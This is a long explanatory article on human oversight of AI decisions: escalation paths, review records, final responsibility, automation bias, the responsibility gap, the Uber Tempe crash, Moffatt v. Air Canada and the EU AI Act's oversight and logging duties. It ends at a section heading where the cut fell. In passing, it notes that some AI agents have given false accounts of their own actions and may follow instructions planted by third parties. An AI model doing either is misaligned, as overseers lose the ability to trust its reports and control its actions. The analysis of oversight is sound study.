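# Escalation, Review Records and Final Human Responsibility in the Oversight of AI Systems

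## What are escalation, review records and final responsibility?

Escalation, review records and final responsibility are three requirements that laws, standards and company policies commonly place on the use of AI in important decisions, such as those in lending, hiring and medical diagnosis. Escalation means passing a doubtful case to a person with more authority or expertise. A review record shows who looked at a case, what they saw, what they decided and why. Final responsibility is the duty of a person or organisation to answer for the outcome and bear its consequences, however much the AI contributed. All three are part of human oversight, in which people monitor an AI system and step in when something goes wrong.

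An AI system usually involves two organisations, a provider and a deployer. The European Commission's *Article 3* page for the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, defines the provider as the body that develops a system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. The deployer is the body that uses the system in its own work. The deployer assigns reviewers, who check the system's outputs and have the power to change or stop them. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) calls these reviewers "operators" in its briefing *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), but in the AI Act an "operator" is a company in the supply chain. Researchers tend to call them "overseers".

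### One loan application

In a hypothetical example, a bank uses an AI system, bought from a software company, to assess personal loan applications. The software company is the provider and the bank is the deployer. Whenever the AI recommends a refusal, a credit officer reviews the recommendation before the bank writes to the applicant. The officer refers cases they cannot settle to a credit manager.

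A woman who has just left one salaried job for a better one applies for a loan. The AI recommends refusal because the income she declares does not match the income in its data. The credit officer finds a letter from the new employer in her file and suspects that the data is out of date. But the bank's rules do not let an officer lend against income from a job still in its probation period. That rule is the trigger, the condition that sends a case up the escalation path, in this case to the credit manager, who can make exceptions. The manager rings the employer, confirms the salary and approves the loan. The manager's approval is an override, which is a reviewer's decision to reject, change or reverse an AI output.

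The bank now holds two kinds of record. The system log automatically records the input data and the system's recommendation. The review record covers what people did and why. It shows that the officer saw the recommendation and the employer's letter, doubted the income figure, and escalated the case because of the probation rule. It also shows that the manager spoke to the employer and approved the loan based on that call. The log alone would show that somebody had pressed "approve", but not why.

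Suppose the borrower later stops paying, and the bank's auditors want to know why it made the loan despite the recommendation. They can read both records and judge whether the manager had good grounds. The manager is accountable to the bank for that judgement, while the bank is accountable to everybody else. It bears the loss, and if it had refused the loan, it would have had to answer the applicant's complaint.

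Each requirement loses most of its value without the others. If no manager has the power to make exceptions, an officer who doubts a refusal has nobody to refer it to, and the refusal stands. If the manager leaves no record, nobody can later tell an approval made on good grounds from a favour to a friend. If nobody has to answer for the outcome, auditors can reconstruct what happened but cannot hold anyone responsible. The requirements also support each other. An officer who will have to answer for a wrongful refusal has a reason to escalate it, and a manager who must write down a reason has to find one before deciding.

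The person with the final say in an escalation path must be able to use that authority in practice. EDPS describes an algorithm that Poland's public employment service used between 2014 and 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories of support. Client advisers had the formal power to override it, but they had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to do so. Some local managers also discouraged or forbade overrides because they feared scrutiny from their superiors. Staff apparently expected to be held accountable for overriding the algorithm but not for following it, and such an arrangement will produce very few overrides even if the rules allow them.

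The EDPS warns that an AI system can register high uncertainty and still proceed if its designers gave it no explicit mechanism for handing the decision to a person.

### Automation bias

A reviewer with real authority may still fail to use it because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of evidence on AI risks, describes two forms of this bias, acting on wrong advice and overlooking problems that the system failed to flag. The credit officer might confirm the refusal even though the employer's letter is in the file. Or she might check the income carefully because the system flagged it, but not notice that one of the debts listed belongs to someone else with the same name.

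Two explanations recur in that survey. Users miss the cues that would have revealed the error, or they believe the machine's judgement is better than their own. A general preference for mental shortcuts strongly predicts the bias, and the size of the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and accountability. If accountability does affect it, final responsibility changes how carefully people look before anything goes wrong. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the AI Act requires that reviewers of high-risk systems be able to stay aware of automation bias, and to disregard, override or reverse a system's output.

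The bias also makes it harder to distinguish advice from decisions. EDPS argues that if a person accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the process has in effect become automated, regardless of who signs at the end. It proposes that where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the deployer should treat the system as though it were deciding alone and oversee it accordingly.

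Rubber-stamping, or approving outputs without assessing them, looks the same from outside but can have a different cause. Under Robodebt, the Australian scheme that matched tax data against welfare recipients' declared income between 2016 and 2019, staff were formally responsible for validating automated debt notices, but many processed them without proper review. According to EDPS, they had the theoretical power and the understanding to override the system, but management targets rewarded the volume of notices over their accuracy. Training in the psychology of automation would have done little to help staff who were measured on speed.

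### In the loop, on the loop, in command

The credit officer reviews each refusal before it takes effect, which is only one form of human oversight. The 2019 ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI on the European Commission's website name three approaches, and *Human Agency and Oversight* reproduces the definitions. A human in the loop can intervene in every decision cycle, which the guidelines call in many cases "neither possible nor desirable". A human on the loop can intervene while the system is being designed and monitors it once it runs. A human in command oversees the system's activity as a whole, including its wider social and legal effects, and decides whether, when and how to use it.

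In the bank, the credit officer is in the loop. If refusals went out automatically while a small team monitored them and pulled out unusual cases, that team would be on the loop. The executives who can withdraw the system from lending altogether are in command.

Each position has a drawback. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls the most distant one "over the loop", meaning that people set objectives and review aggregate performance. This kind of review can handle large volumes but detects harm to individuals late. The book recommends layering the positions by stakes, with a person in the loop for decisions above a certain value or for vulnerable people. It adds that review from over the loop needs a record of actions rather than predictions. The bank's executives need to know whom the bank refused, and they learn little from a file of predicted defaults.

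These labels are easy to apply inconsistently. In *AI and Human Oversight*, Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025) match each position to a level of risk, from a human on the loop for low-risk uses to a human in command for the highest-risk ones. They rate their bank-loan scenario as high risk, so they put in command a loan officer or risk manager who has the final say on the application and can also pause the system if systematic bias appears. Yet elsewhere in the paper they give credit approval as an example of work for a human in the loop. The problem is that the scenario gives one person two powers that most banks would separate. A credit manager who decides a loan can rarely switch the system off, and the executive who can do so will never see the application. An organisation therefore needs separate escalation routes for concerns about individual cases and concerns about the system.

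### The Dagstuhl framework

The fullest attempt so far to combine these elements came out of a summer 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science, with participants from computing, psychology, philosophy and law. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity by people, aimed at "sufficiently mitigating" the risks that an AI system brings to a particular task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law indicates that they should. Oversight succeeds if it makes harm less likely and less severe.

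In that definition, "deliberate" means that an organisation has assigned the job to particular people and trained them for it, so a colleague who happens to notice a mistake does not count as oversight. "Sufficiently" is less precise. In *Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, the seminar's legal working group concluded that setting any threshold for sufficient oversight requires a normative judgement, because legal criteria alone cannot settle it. Someone at the bank, for example, has to decide how many wrongful refusals are tolerable.

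The framework has at least three layers of oversight. In the real-time layer, people halt, change or override single outputs before they do harm, as the credit officer and the credit manager do. In the systemic layer, people look across many cases and change the system or the workflow around it. At the bank, an analyst might notice that the AI keeps refusing people who have recently changed jobs, and then get the supplier to correct the data feed. In the compliance layer, people enforce legal and contractual obligations. A compliance officer at the bank could use customers' complaints to demand a correction. Gaube and colleagues define this layer as monitoring in real time, which fits poorly with their own worked examples, where compliance staff mostly rely on scheduled audits and incident reports.

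People in every layer repeat the same loop: they monitor, assess the risk, decide and intervene, then use what they observe in the next round. The credit officer monitors by comparing the recommendation with the file. She assesses the risk that the bank will turn away a sound borrower because of stale data. She decides that the case is beyond her authority, and she intervenes by sending it to the manager. Escalation is therefore a form of intervention, as are correcting an output and halting a process. She can also escalate across layers by separately warning the analyst that the income data looks old.

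Human oversight fails if the reviewer lacks information or power. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024) set out four conditions for an effective overseer: enough causal power over the system and its effects, access to the relevant facts, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. They argue that the first three together are enough to make someone morally responsible. A credit officer who could see only the AI's score, or whose "reject" button did nothing, would not be an effective overseer, and it is hard to see why she should be blamed for the result.

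### What the template turned up in hiring

Gaube and colleagues turned the framework into a documentation template. An organisation first describes the task, including its goals and risks, the AI system, the people who use it and the organisational setting. For each layer of oversight, it then describes the oversight task, any supporting technology, the personnel and the organisation around them, and how those people carry out each step of the loop. The template covers all three requirements. Escalation procedures go under the duties of personnel and the organisation's reporting mechanisms, the recorded rationale goes under the decision step, and there are entries for who holds which responsibility and which body allocated it.

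The seminar participants tried the template on air traffic control, automated insulin delivery, medical diagnosis and hiring. In the hiring case, an AI system transcribes recorded video interviews and scores each applicant's fit for the job from 0 to 100. Poor audio is known to cause transcription errors and lower scores, especially for applicants whose first language is not English. A hiring manager checks whether each applicant's score is usable, a technician monitors benchmarks across groups, and compliance officers judge whether reported problems amount to unfairness.

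When the participants wrote down the roles and decision thresholds, they found a risk of diffusion of responsibility between two formally designated overseers, each of whom could leave a problem to the other. The paper does not identify the pair, but the completed template suggests a plausible example. The hiring manager, who also has to fill posts quickly, could see a garbled transcript and assume that the technician is dealing with transcription quality, while the technician sees acceptable averages and assumes that the manager is setting aside the bad cases. The instructions would not prevent this, because they only require all overseers to intervene at their own discretion and to document their work by reporting to the other layers. The exercise used an illustrative case, so it is not evidence of how often such gaps occur in real personnel departments, but it does suggest that an organisation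 can find one on paper before it affects an applicant.

The bank's process has the same weakness. The officer may escalate without much scrutiny because the manager will look at the case anyway, and the manager may approve quickly because the officer has already read the file. A second reviewer is still a standard safeguard, known as the four-eyes principle. EDPS distinguishes a sequential version, in which the second person reviews the first one's decision, from a parallel version, in which both assess the case without knowing the other's view, which keeps the first judgement from influencing the second. The bank's process is sequential, so its rules need to state which of the two must verify the applicant's income, and the review record needs to show that this person did.

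## Why is final responsibility kept outside the model?

If a bank refuses a loan because its AI wrongly recommended doing so, the bank is responsible, not the AI. Four arguments support this arrangement, and it helps to separate them because a more capable AI, or one with legal status, would undermine some but not others.

### Four arguments

The most familiar argument is that nobody can punish a model or make it pay. *No One to Blame* (2026) calls this "sanction incapacity" and quotes an AI strategy adviser who saw little point in punishing a machine that nobody can rehabilitate.

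The part of this argument about payment is weak. A model owns nothing today, but companies have no bodies or feelings and still pay damages, because the law lets them own property. A legislature could similarly attach a compensation fund or compulsory insurance to an AI system. Punishing a model is harder. A fine deters a company because people inside it stand to lose money or their jobs. Retraining a model may stop it from repeating an error, but that is a repair, and a real penalty has to set back the interests of its target. An AI system might one day have such interests, so the argument depends on what the systems are like. It also depends on the law. According to *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), an AI cannot be legally responsible for its actions because it lacks personhood, intent or capacity. A legislature could vote to grant it legal personhood.

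The second argument concerns the account that a refused applicant can demand. A credit manager who gives an account accepts the decision as her own, explains her reasons and commits to putting things right if those reasons were bad. A model can produce a fluent explanation, but it may not describe what actually led to the output, and some AI agents have given false accounts of their own actions. Nothing commits the model to its explanation afterwards, and the provider may replace the model next month. Better tools for checking explanations would help with accuracy but not with commitment, which requires something that lasts and keeps its promises.

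*Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) takes the stricter position that systems built on optimisation cannot respond to norms at all and, because "normative standing" is all or nothing, bear no accountability. If so, making such systems more capable would not make them accountable. The all-or-nothing premise is open to doubt, though, because people routinely treat teenagers as partly responsible for what they do.

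Another reason is that capability alone does not give a model authority. A tax inspector may demand money from a stranger because a statute created the office and somebody lawfully appointed the inspector to it, and even a brilliant accountant may not do so without that appointment. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) argues that public bodies keep their democratic legitimacy only if they attribute all responsibility to moral agents. It treats AI systems like suppliers and consultants, whose contributions can make it less clear who is responsible but do not relieve officials of their responsibility.

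A parliament could in principle change this by creating an office and giving an AI the legal status to hold it. Citizens would still need a way to remove the AI and someone to blame for appointing it, so final responsibility would still rest with people. The argument is weaker for a private bank, which lends its own money by contract and exercises no public power over the people it turns away.

The rule that nobody should be the final judge of their own work applies to people as well as machines. Judges do not hear appeals against their own rulings, because whoever made an error is badly placed to see it and may have a reason to hide it. Neither greater capability nor legal status would remove this problem for an AI system, and greater capability may make the remaining errors harder for anyone else to find. But the rule requires only a separate checker, which could be a second AI system if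 it did not share the first one's blind spots. At the bank, a second model given the same out-of-date income data would confirm the refusal. The case for having a person or organisation at the end of the chain therefore has to rest on the other three arguments, which, unlike this one, could weaken.

### The responsibility gap

Keeping responsibility outside the model does not mean that anyone else can fairly carry it. Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that in some cases nobody can. Traditionally, the manufacturer or operator of a machine answers for what it does. Matthias held that neither can predict a learning machine's future behaviour, even in principle, and that it is wrong to hold people responsible for what they could not predict. He concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept harms for which nobody is responsible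 under the traditional concepts.

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* extends the reasoning to AI agents. Neither the developer nor the user who instructed the agent can foresee what it will do, because it may make errors or follow instructions that a third party has planted in its input. When several agents interact, no single contribution explains the result, which is a problem of "many hands". *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) goes further and offers a proof that accountability is impossible under formally specified conditions. To apply the theorem to a given bank or hospital, somebody would have to show that it meets those conditions.

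At the other extreme, *Agency and Architectural Limits* calls the gap a mirage, arguing that if the AI can bear no responsibility, all of it stays with the designers, deployers and operators. But Matthias's worry, which never depended on the machine being partly responsible, was that the people might not be responsible either. Showing that the machine bears no responsibility does not establish that they do.

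A better reply is that the bank may still be to blame even if its AI is unpredictable. The bank cannot predict which applicants the AI will wrongly refuse, but it can predict that there will be some and estimate how many, and it chose to use the system anyway. The kind of responsibility also matters. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, point out that some legal liability requires only a fairly simple causal connection to the harm, while criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. A machine's unpredictability is therefore a much smaller obstacle to compensating a victim than to finding a culprit.

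### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven wrote mainly about autonomous weapons, where the usual demand is for "meaningful human control". They argue that putting a person in the loop does not guarantee this control, because someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on is in the loop but controls very little. They propose two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

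The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the relevant facts around it. If those reasons or facts had been different, the system should have behaved differently in the right way. One image classifier learned to tell wolves from huskies by looking for snow in the background. It gave correct answers while following the wrong feature, and it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. The bank's AI fails in a similar way with the woman who changed jobs. If her new salary had been twice as high, it still would not have matched the old data, and the AI would have made the same recommendation.

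The tracing condition requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system can understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may legitimately hold that person to account for those effects. The idea comes from cases like drunk driving, where a driver too drunk to control the car is still responsible because they chose to drink.

The same person must both understand the system and accept responsibility for its use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but regard its use as the commanders' business, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Everyone acts in good faith, but nobody meets both conditions. The same could happen at the bank if the software company's engineers knew that the income data became outdated, while the executives responsible for lending believed it was current.

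On this view, an organisation can create a responsibility gap and can close one by training people or passing on what the engineers know. Users have a duty to check whether the system will let them meet their obligations, and designers have a duty to make that check feasible. This answers Matthias more usefully than insisting that somebody must be responsible.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's conditions for control leave open how responsive a system must be and to whose reasons. By their own account, a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack can meet both conditions, so control does not guarantee good conduct. The tracing condition may also be very hard to meet when a system's developers cannot predict how it will behave in unfamiliar situations. Matthias's problem then returns in a smaller form, although a deployer that can find nobody with the necessary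 understanding has a good reason not to deploy the system.

### Electronic persons

Another way to fill the gap is to make the machine itself legally responsible. In February 2017 the European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* asked the European Commission for legislation on robots and AI. The Parliament wanted the Commission to consider "a specific legal status for robots in the long run", as Pinsent Masons' *Robots might have 'electronic persons' status under future EU laws* reported. The request did not give robots any rights or duties.

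If a robot were a legal person, someone it injured could claim against it without having to work out whether the designer, the owner or the supplier of the training data had caused the harm. The robot would pay from its own fund or insurance. The law already treats companies as persons for similar reasons. The case is strongest for AI agents with no identifiable owner, because a victim may otherwise have nobody to claim against. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) describes these agents as the most difficult challenge for assigning responsibility.

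One objection is that somebody must still supply the money, and a legislature can require a fund or insurance without creating a new kind of person. Another is that a provider could use the status as a shield, placing its riskiest system in a thinly funded electronic person and leaving victims to share whatever the fund held. The comparison with companies is also weaker than it looks, because a company acts through directors and staff whom others can dismiss or prosecute, while an electronic person may have nobody behind it. Legal personality would also give official backing to a practice that *No One to Blame* warns is already happening, in which users shift accountability onto systems that behave like people.

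These objections seem decisive for a system with a known provider and deployer. An agent with no owner is a harder case, but even there an electronic person with no assets would not be worth suing. A rule requiring somebody to register and insure each agent would do more for the victim.

### The moral crumple zone

Keeping responsibility with humans can also go wrong if the wrong person is held responsible. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) takes its name from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator with limited control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails. This protects the technology's reputation and draws attention away from the people who designed and managed it.

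One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off emergency pumps because they thought there was too much water in the system, but it was draining through a jammed valve. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which misled them because it stayed full. Managers had also put up with clogged filters for weeks. Newspapers still ran headlines blaming human error, by which they meant the operators' error.

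Elish found a related mismatch in aviation. The autopilot flies most of a typical flight, but US rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft. Under certification standards, an autopilot counts as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so if the handover then goes badly, only the pilot can be counted as having failed.

She does not claim this always happens. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave patients massive overdoses, and the blame went to the manufacturer's software, partly because investigators had months to establish the cause before the press took an interest. She studies public blame rather than legal liability, and her evidence, a handful of well-known accidents, shows how the pattern arises but not how common it is.

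### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the final seconds from the car's data and cameras. The sequence below comes from its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

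| Seconds before impact | Automated system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Driving at about 44 mph | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", discarding her earlier movements at each change | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Registers an emergency and holds back braking for one second, with no alert | Looking down |
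| About 1 | Still holding back | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages as she takes over | Starts to steer |

Uber's engineers had added the one-second delay because they feared that false alarms would make the car brake hard unnecessarily. If the car could no longer avoid a collision after the delay, the system did not brake hard even to soften the impact. The design left emergencies to the operator, but an operator who relied on the alert would have had a fifth of a second to react.

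Vasquez's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she spent about a third of the time the car was moving looking down towards the centre console. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash. It concluded that the probable cause was her failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone.

The investigators listed Uber's failings as contributing factors. The company had switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking to avoid possible radar interference. About five months before the crash, it had cut the crew from two operators to one. It had no dedicated safety manager, and it rarely reviewed the footage from the cameras pointed at its operators. The checks it did make between April 2017 and February 2018 had caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy, so it could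 have expected more violations. The investigators described long lapses of attention as a typical effect of automation, and wrote that humans are "very poor" at monitoring an automated system for failures.

The legal consequences fell mainly on Vasquez. Prosecutors in Maricopa County had previously worked with Uber, so they passed the charging decision to neighbouring Yavapai County. Its attorney, Polk (2019), replied in a one-page letter that there was no basis for holding the company criminally liable. She gave no reasons and recommended expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. Newsday (2023) reported that she pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. Her lawyers said that the show was playing on a phone on the passenger seat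 and that she had been looking at a work messaging program on another phone. According to Meyer (2019), Uber settled with Herzberg's family and closed its Arizona testing programme. When it resumed testing elsewhere in December 2018, it put two operators in each car, monitored their attention in real time and left the Volvo's emergency braking on.

Elish, writing before the final report, described the crash as a likely crumple zone, but the later evidence fits that description less clearly. Vasquez had a brake pedal, a clear view and enough time to stop, so it was fair to hold her responsible for not watching the road. But she had no say in the decisions to disable the automatic braking and leave the passenger seat empty, which also made the death more likely. The NTSB investigates to prevent further accidents and does not assign blame, so its ranking of causes is a poor guide to how much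 blame each party deserves.

### Air Canada's chatbot

In a much smaller case, the organisation was held directly responsible. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, a chatbot on Air Canada's website told Moffatt that customers could apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling. The same answer linked to a page that contradicted this. Moffatt bought two flights at full price, and the airline refused the refund.

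In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024), the airline argued before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers, who decided the claim, took this to mean, in effect, that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity", and called it a remarkable submission. He held that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. He also found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers had no reason to check one part of a website against another. He awarded C$650.88 in damages, for a total of C$812.02 with interest and fees.

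Rivers placed the duty to take care on the airline itself, so there was no responsibility gap. He did not ask whether anyone there could have predicted the chatbot's answer, or look for an employee to blame. This was a small-claims decision, and the defence was weak because the airline did not explain its argument or produce the contract terms it relied on. The case is still a fair example of how ordinary law can deal with a machine's mistake when the remedy is money.

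### The powers that make responsibility fair

An organisation can fairly owe compensation for an AI system's errors simply because it chose to use the system and can spread the cost, but blaming an individual requires more. *A Moral Agency Framework* holds that those who answer for outcomes need both discretion and something to lose, and that people in a crumple zone have something to lose but no discretion.

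Discretion depends on having power over the system, access to the facts, and enough time to use both. The first two are among the conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for an effective overseer. Vasquez largely had all three, but had no warning that the car was holding back its brakes.

Organisations most easily overlook the power to influence working conditions, such as the right to refuse a shift without a second operator or to have a system withdrawn until somebody fixes it. Few front-line staff have that power, so responsibility for the conditions should go to whoever sets them, including senior managers. At the bank, the credit officer can fairly be held responsible for ignoring a letter in the file. But if the bank gives her two minutes per case and doesn't tell her that the data is stale, it should be responsible for the letters she didn't have time to open.

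## What do laws and standards require?

The EU's AI Act will soon require some deployers to give their reviewers the support they need, so a bank that gives its credit officer two minutes per case will face a legal question as well as a moral one. The Act treats the reviewer as a safety feature that certain systems must have. Under data protection law, the reviewer's involvement helps determine which rules apply, because the strict rules on automated decisions apply only if no person was properly involved. Companies therefore have a reason to exaggerate human involvement, and courts and regulators have had to work out what counts as proper involvement.

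### Which systems the AI Act covers

The Act's main oversight duties apply only to high-risk systems. Annex III lists one group of these, which includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness or filter job applications, so the bank's system is in this group. Another group, under Annex I, is AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

The bank's system remains high-risk even if a credit officer reviews its output. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) explains that under the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, human review does not change a system's high-risk status, however close the review, because it does not change what the provider built the system to do. The law firm Arthur Cox adds that under the draft, a high-risk system needs human oversight to comply.

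Providers of Annex III systems can claim an exemption for minor tasks, such as preparing material for a later human assessment. How people use the output may help to prove that the task is minor. In an example from the draft, cited by Data Protection Report, software that extracts information from CVs can qualify, but a tool that ranks candidates cannot. The exemption does not apply if the system profiles people, and a system that scores loan applicants almost certainly does.

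The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) presents the Commission's view, which is not yet settled law. The draft states that it is non-binding and leaves authoritative interpretation to the EU's Court of Justice. According to *Draft high-risk guidelines*, from the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026.

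The duties do not apply yet. In July 2026, EU lawmakers passed the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the Act. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moves the start date for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 and sets 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. Its stated reason is that technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

The treatment of older systems may matter more than the delay. A system that reaches the market before the Act's high-risk rules start to apply to it stays outside them unless its design later changes significantly. The relevant date is when the first unit of that type and model went on sale or into use in the EU. A bank could therefore install an unchanged 2027 model in 2029 and apparently have none of the duties described here. For systems intended for public authorities, providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the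 design stays the same. Many providers retrain and update their models often, so much will depend on what regulators accept as a "significant" change.

### Powers for reviewers and duties for deployers

Article 14 is mostly about how the provider designs the system. The European Commission's text requires that reviewers can understand the system's limits, notice when it behaves abnormally, interpret its output correctly, disregard, override or reverse that output, and decide not to use the system. They must also be able to bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or a similar procedure. The provider can build these measures into the product or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate", so a loan-scoring tool need not have the same controls as a surgical robot.

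According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A deployer whose reviewers were as poorly trained and supported as Poland's client advisers would struggle to meet that standard. Deployers can otherwise organise their staff as they choose.

Neither article requires an escalation path for individual cases. The credit officer must be able to override the AI, but the bank does not have to appoint a credit manager to whom she can refer a case she cannot settle. "Necessary support" could sensibly be read to include somebody to consult, though a bank that gave its officer full authority and good training could reasonably reply that the text requires nothing more.

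The rules are stricter for remote biometric identification, such as comparing faces in a crowd with a watchlist. At least two competent people must separately verify and confirm a match before anyone acts on it. "Separately" suggests the parallel version of the four-eyes principle, though the article doesn't forbid the second person from seeing the first one's answer. EU or national law may waive the rule in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where a wrong match can do great harm, if lawmakers consider the rule disproportionate.

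Article 26 also requires police to get authorisation for a targeted search for a suspect or convicted person in recorded material. The authorisation must come from a court, or from an administrative authority whose decisions are binding, either beforehand or within 48 hours. If the court or authority refuses, police must stop the search and delete the personal data linked to it. They do not need authorisation for the initial identification of a potential suspect from objective facts linked to the offence. This is the closest the Act's oversight rules come to escalation, but police need authorisation to use the system and do not have to refer doubtful matches to the authority.

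### System logs, but no general duty to record reasons

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The European Commission's *Article 12* page gives three purposes for these logs: spotting risks and substantial modifications, helping the provider monitor the product after sale, and helping the deployer monitor its operation. The logs of remote biometric identification systems must also show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match, and who verified the result.

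Article 19, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19*, requires providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers. Banks and other financial institutions keep their logs with the documentation that financial services law already requires. Six months is short for many decisions. A borrower may stop paying two years into a loan, and a rejected job applicant may learn only much later that others had the same experience. The Act also requires a period "appropriate to the intended purpose", which should mean longer for a loan, but it sets no figure above the minimum.

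None of these articles requires a reviewer to write down why they approved or overrode an output. Even the log in the biometric case, which must identify the people who checked the match, need not include their reasons. The bank could comply with Articles 12, 14, 19 and 26 without recording that its manager rang the employer.

Article 86 comes closest to requiring reasons. Someone significantly and adversely affected by a decision based on an Annex III system's output can usually ask the deployer to explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. A bank would struggle to explain a refusal without a record of the review, so the duty to explain implies keeping one. But only the person adversely affected has this right, so the manager's override in favour of the woman who changed jobs would create no duty to explain, even though the bank's auditors may badly want to know the reason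 if she later defaults on the loan.

Some commentators read more into Article 12. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that ordinary logs of inputs, outputs and errors are not enough to comply where people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight. The appliedAI Institute's *Record keeping* guidance recommends logging users' changes and actions. This is sound engineering advice, since the bank could not study overrides that it never recorded, but it is harder to defend as a reading of Article 12. The lawmakers required logs to identify human reviewers for only one kind of system, which suggests that they chose not to require it for the rest.

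Technical standards could fill in some of the detail. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, one that the Commission has requested and listed in the EU's Official Journal, is legally presumed to comply with the matching requirements. No such standard on logging was ready by mid-2026. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported in June that the international logging standard, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached its final draft and that the European one, prEN 18229-1, had gone out for comment. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the May draft of the European standard, has only "Logging" in its title, although earlier plans for the same part also covered transparency and human oversight. Providers therefore have a draft to follow on logging but less guidance on designing for reviewers.

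### Suspending a system and reporting incidents

The Act sets much stricter requirements for problems with the system as a whole. Suppose an analyst at the bank finds that the AI refuses women returning from maternity leave far more often than similar applicants. If the bank has reason to think that the system, used as instructed, threatens people's health, safety or fundamental rights, the bank must suspend use and tell the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay under Article 26. Financial institutions can meet the article's duty to monitor the system by following the governance rules that already apply to them.

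After a serious incident, the deployer must immediately tell the provider first, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. Serious incidents include deaths, serious damage to health or property, severe disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The provider must then report to the authorities. According to the European Commission's *Article 73* page, it must do so as soon as it establishes that the system caused the incident, or that this is reasonably likely. The outer limits run from when the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident:

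- 15 days in ordinary cases
- 10 days if somebody has died
- two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure

A provider that needs more time may submit an incomplete first report. It must investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause, because a hurried repair might destroy evidence.

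It is less clear when the reporting duty takes effect. Article 73 is in Chapter IX of the Act, and the Omnibus postponed only parts of Chapter III, so the duty appears to have applied since August 2026. But the postponed parts include the rules that make a system high-risk, so there are arguably no high-risk systems to report on until December 2027. A provider that learns of a death before then would be unwise to rely on this argument, since product safety or medical device law may require a report anyway.

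The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes incident reporting as an early warning system that also establishes clear accountability for providers and, to some extent, users. The reporting rules specify who must report an incident, but not who must compensate the victim. The rest of the Act doesn't settle this either, relying instead on fines for providers and deployers that neglect their duties. The Commission had proposed a separate directive to make claims over AI harm easier, but withdrew it in 2025. A borrower wrongly refused a loan must therefore seek compensation under other laws.

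### GDPR Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

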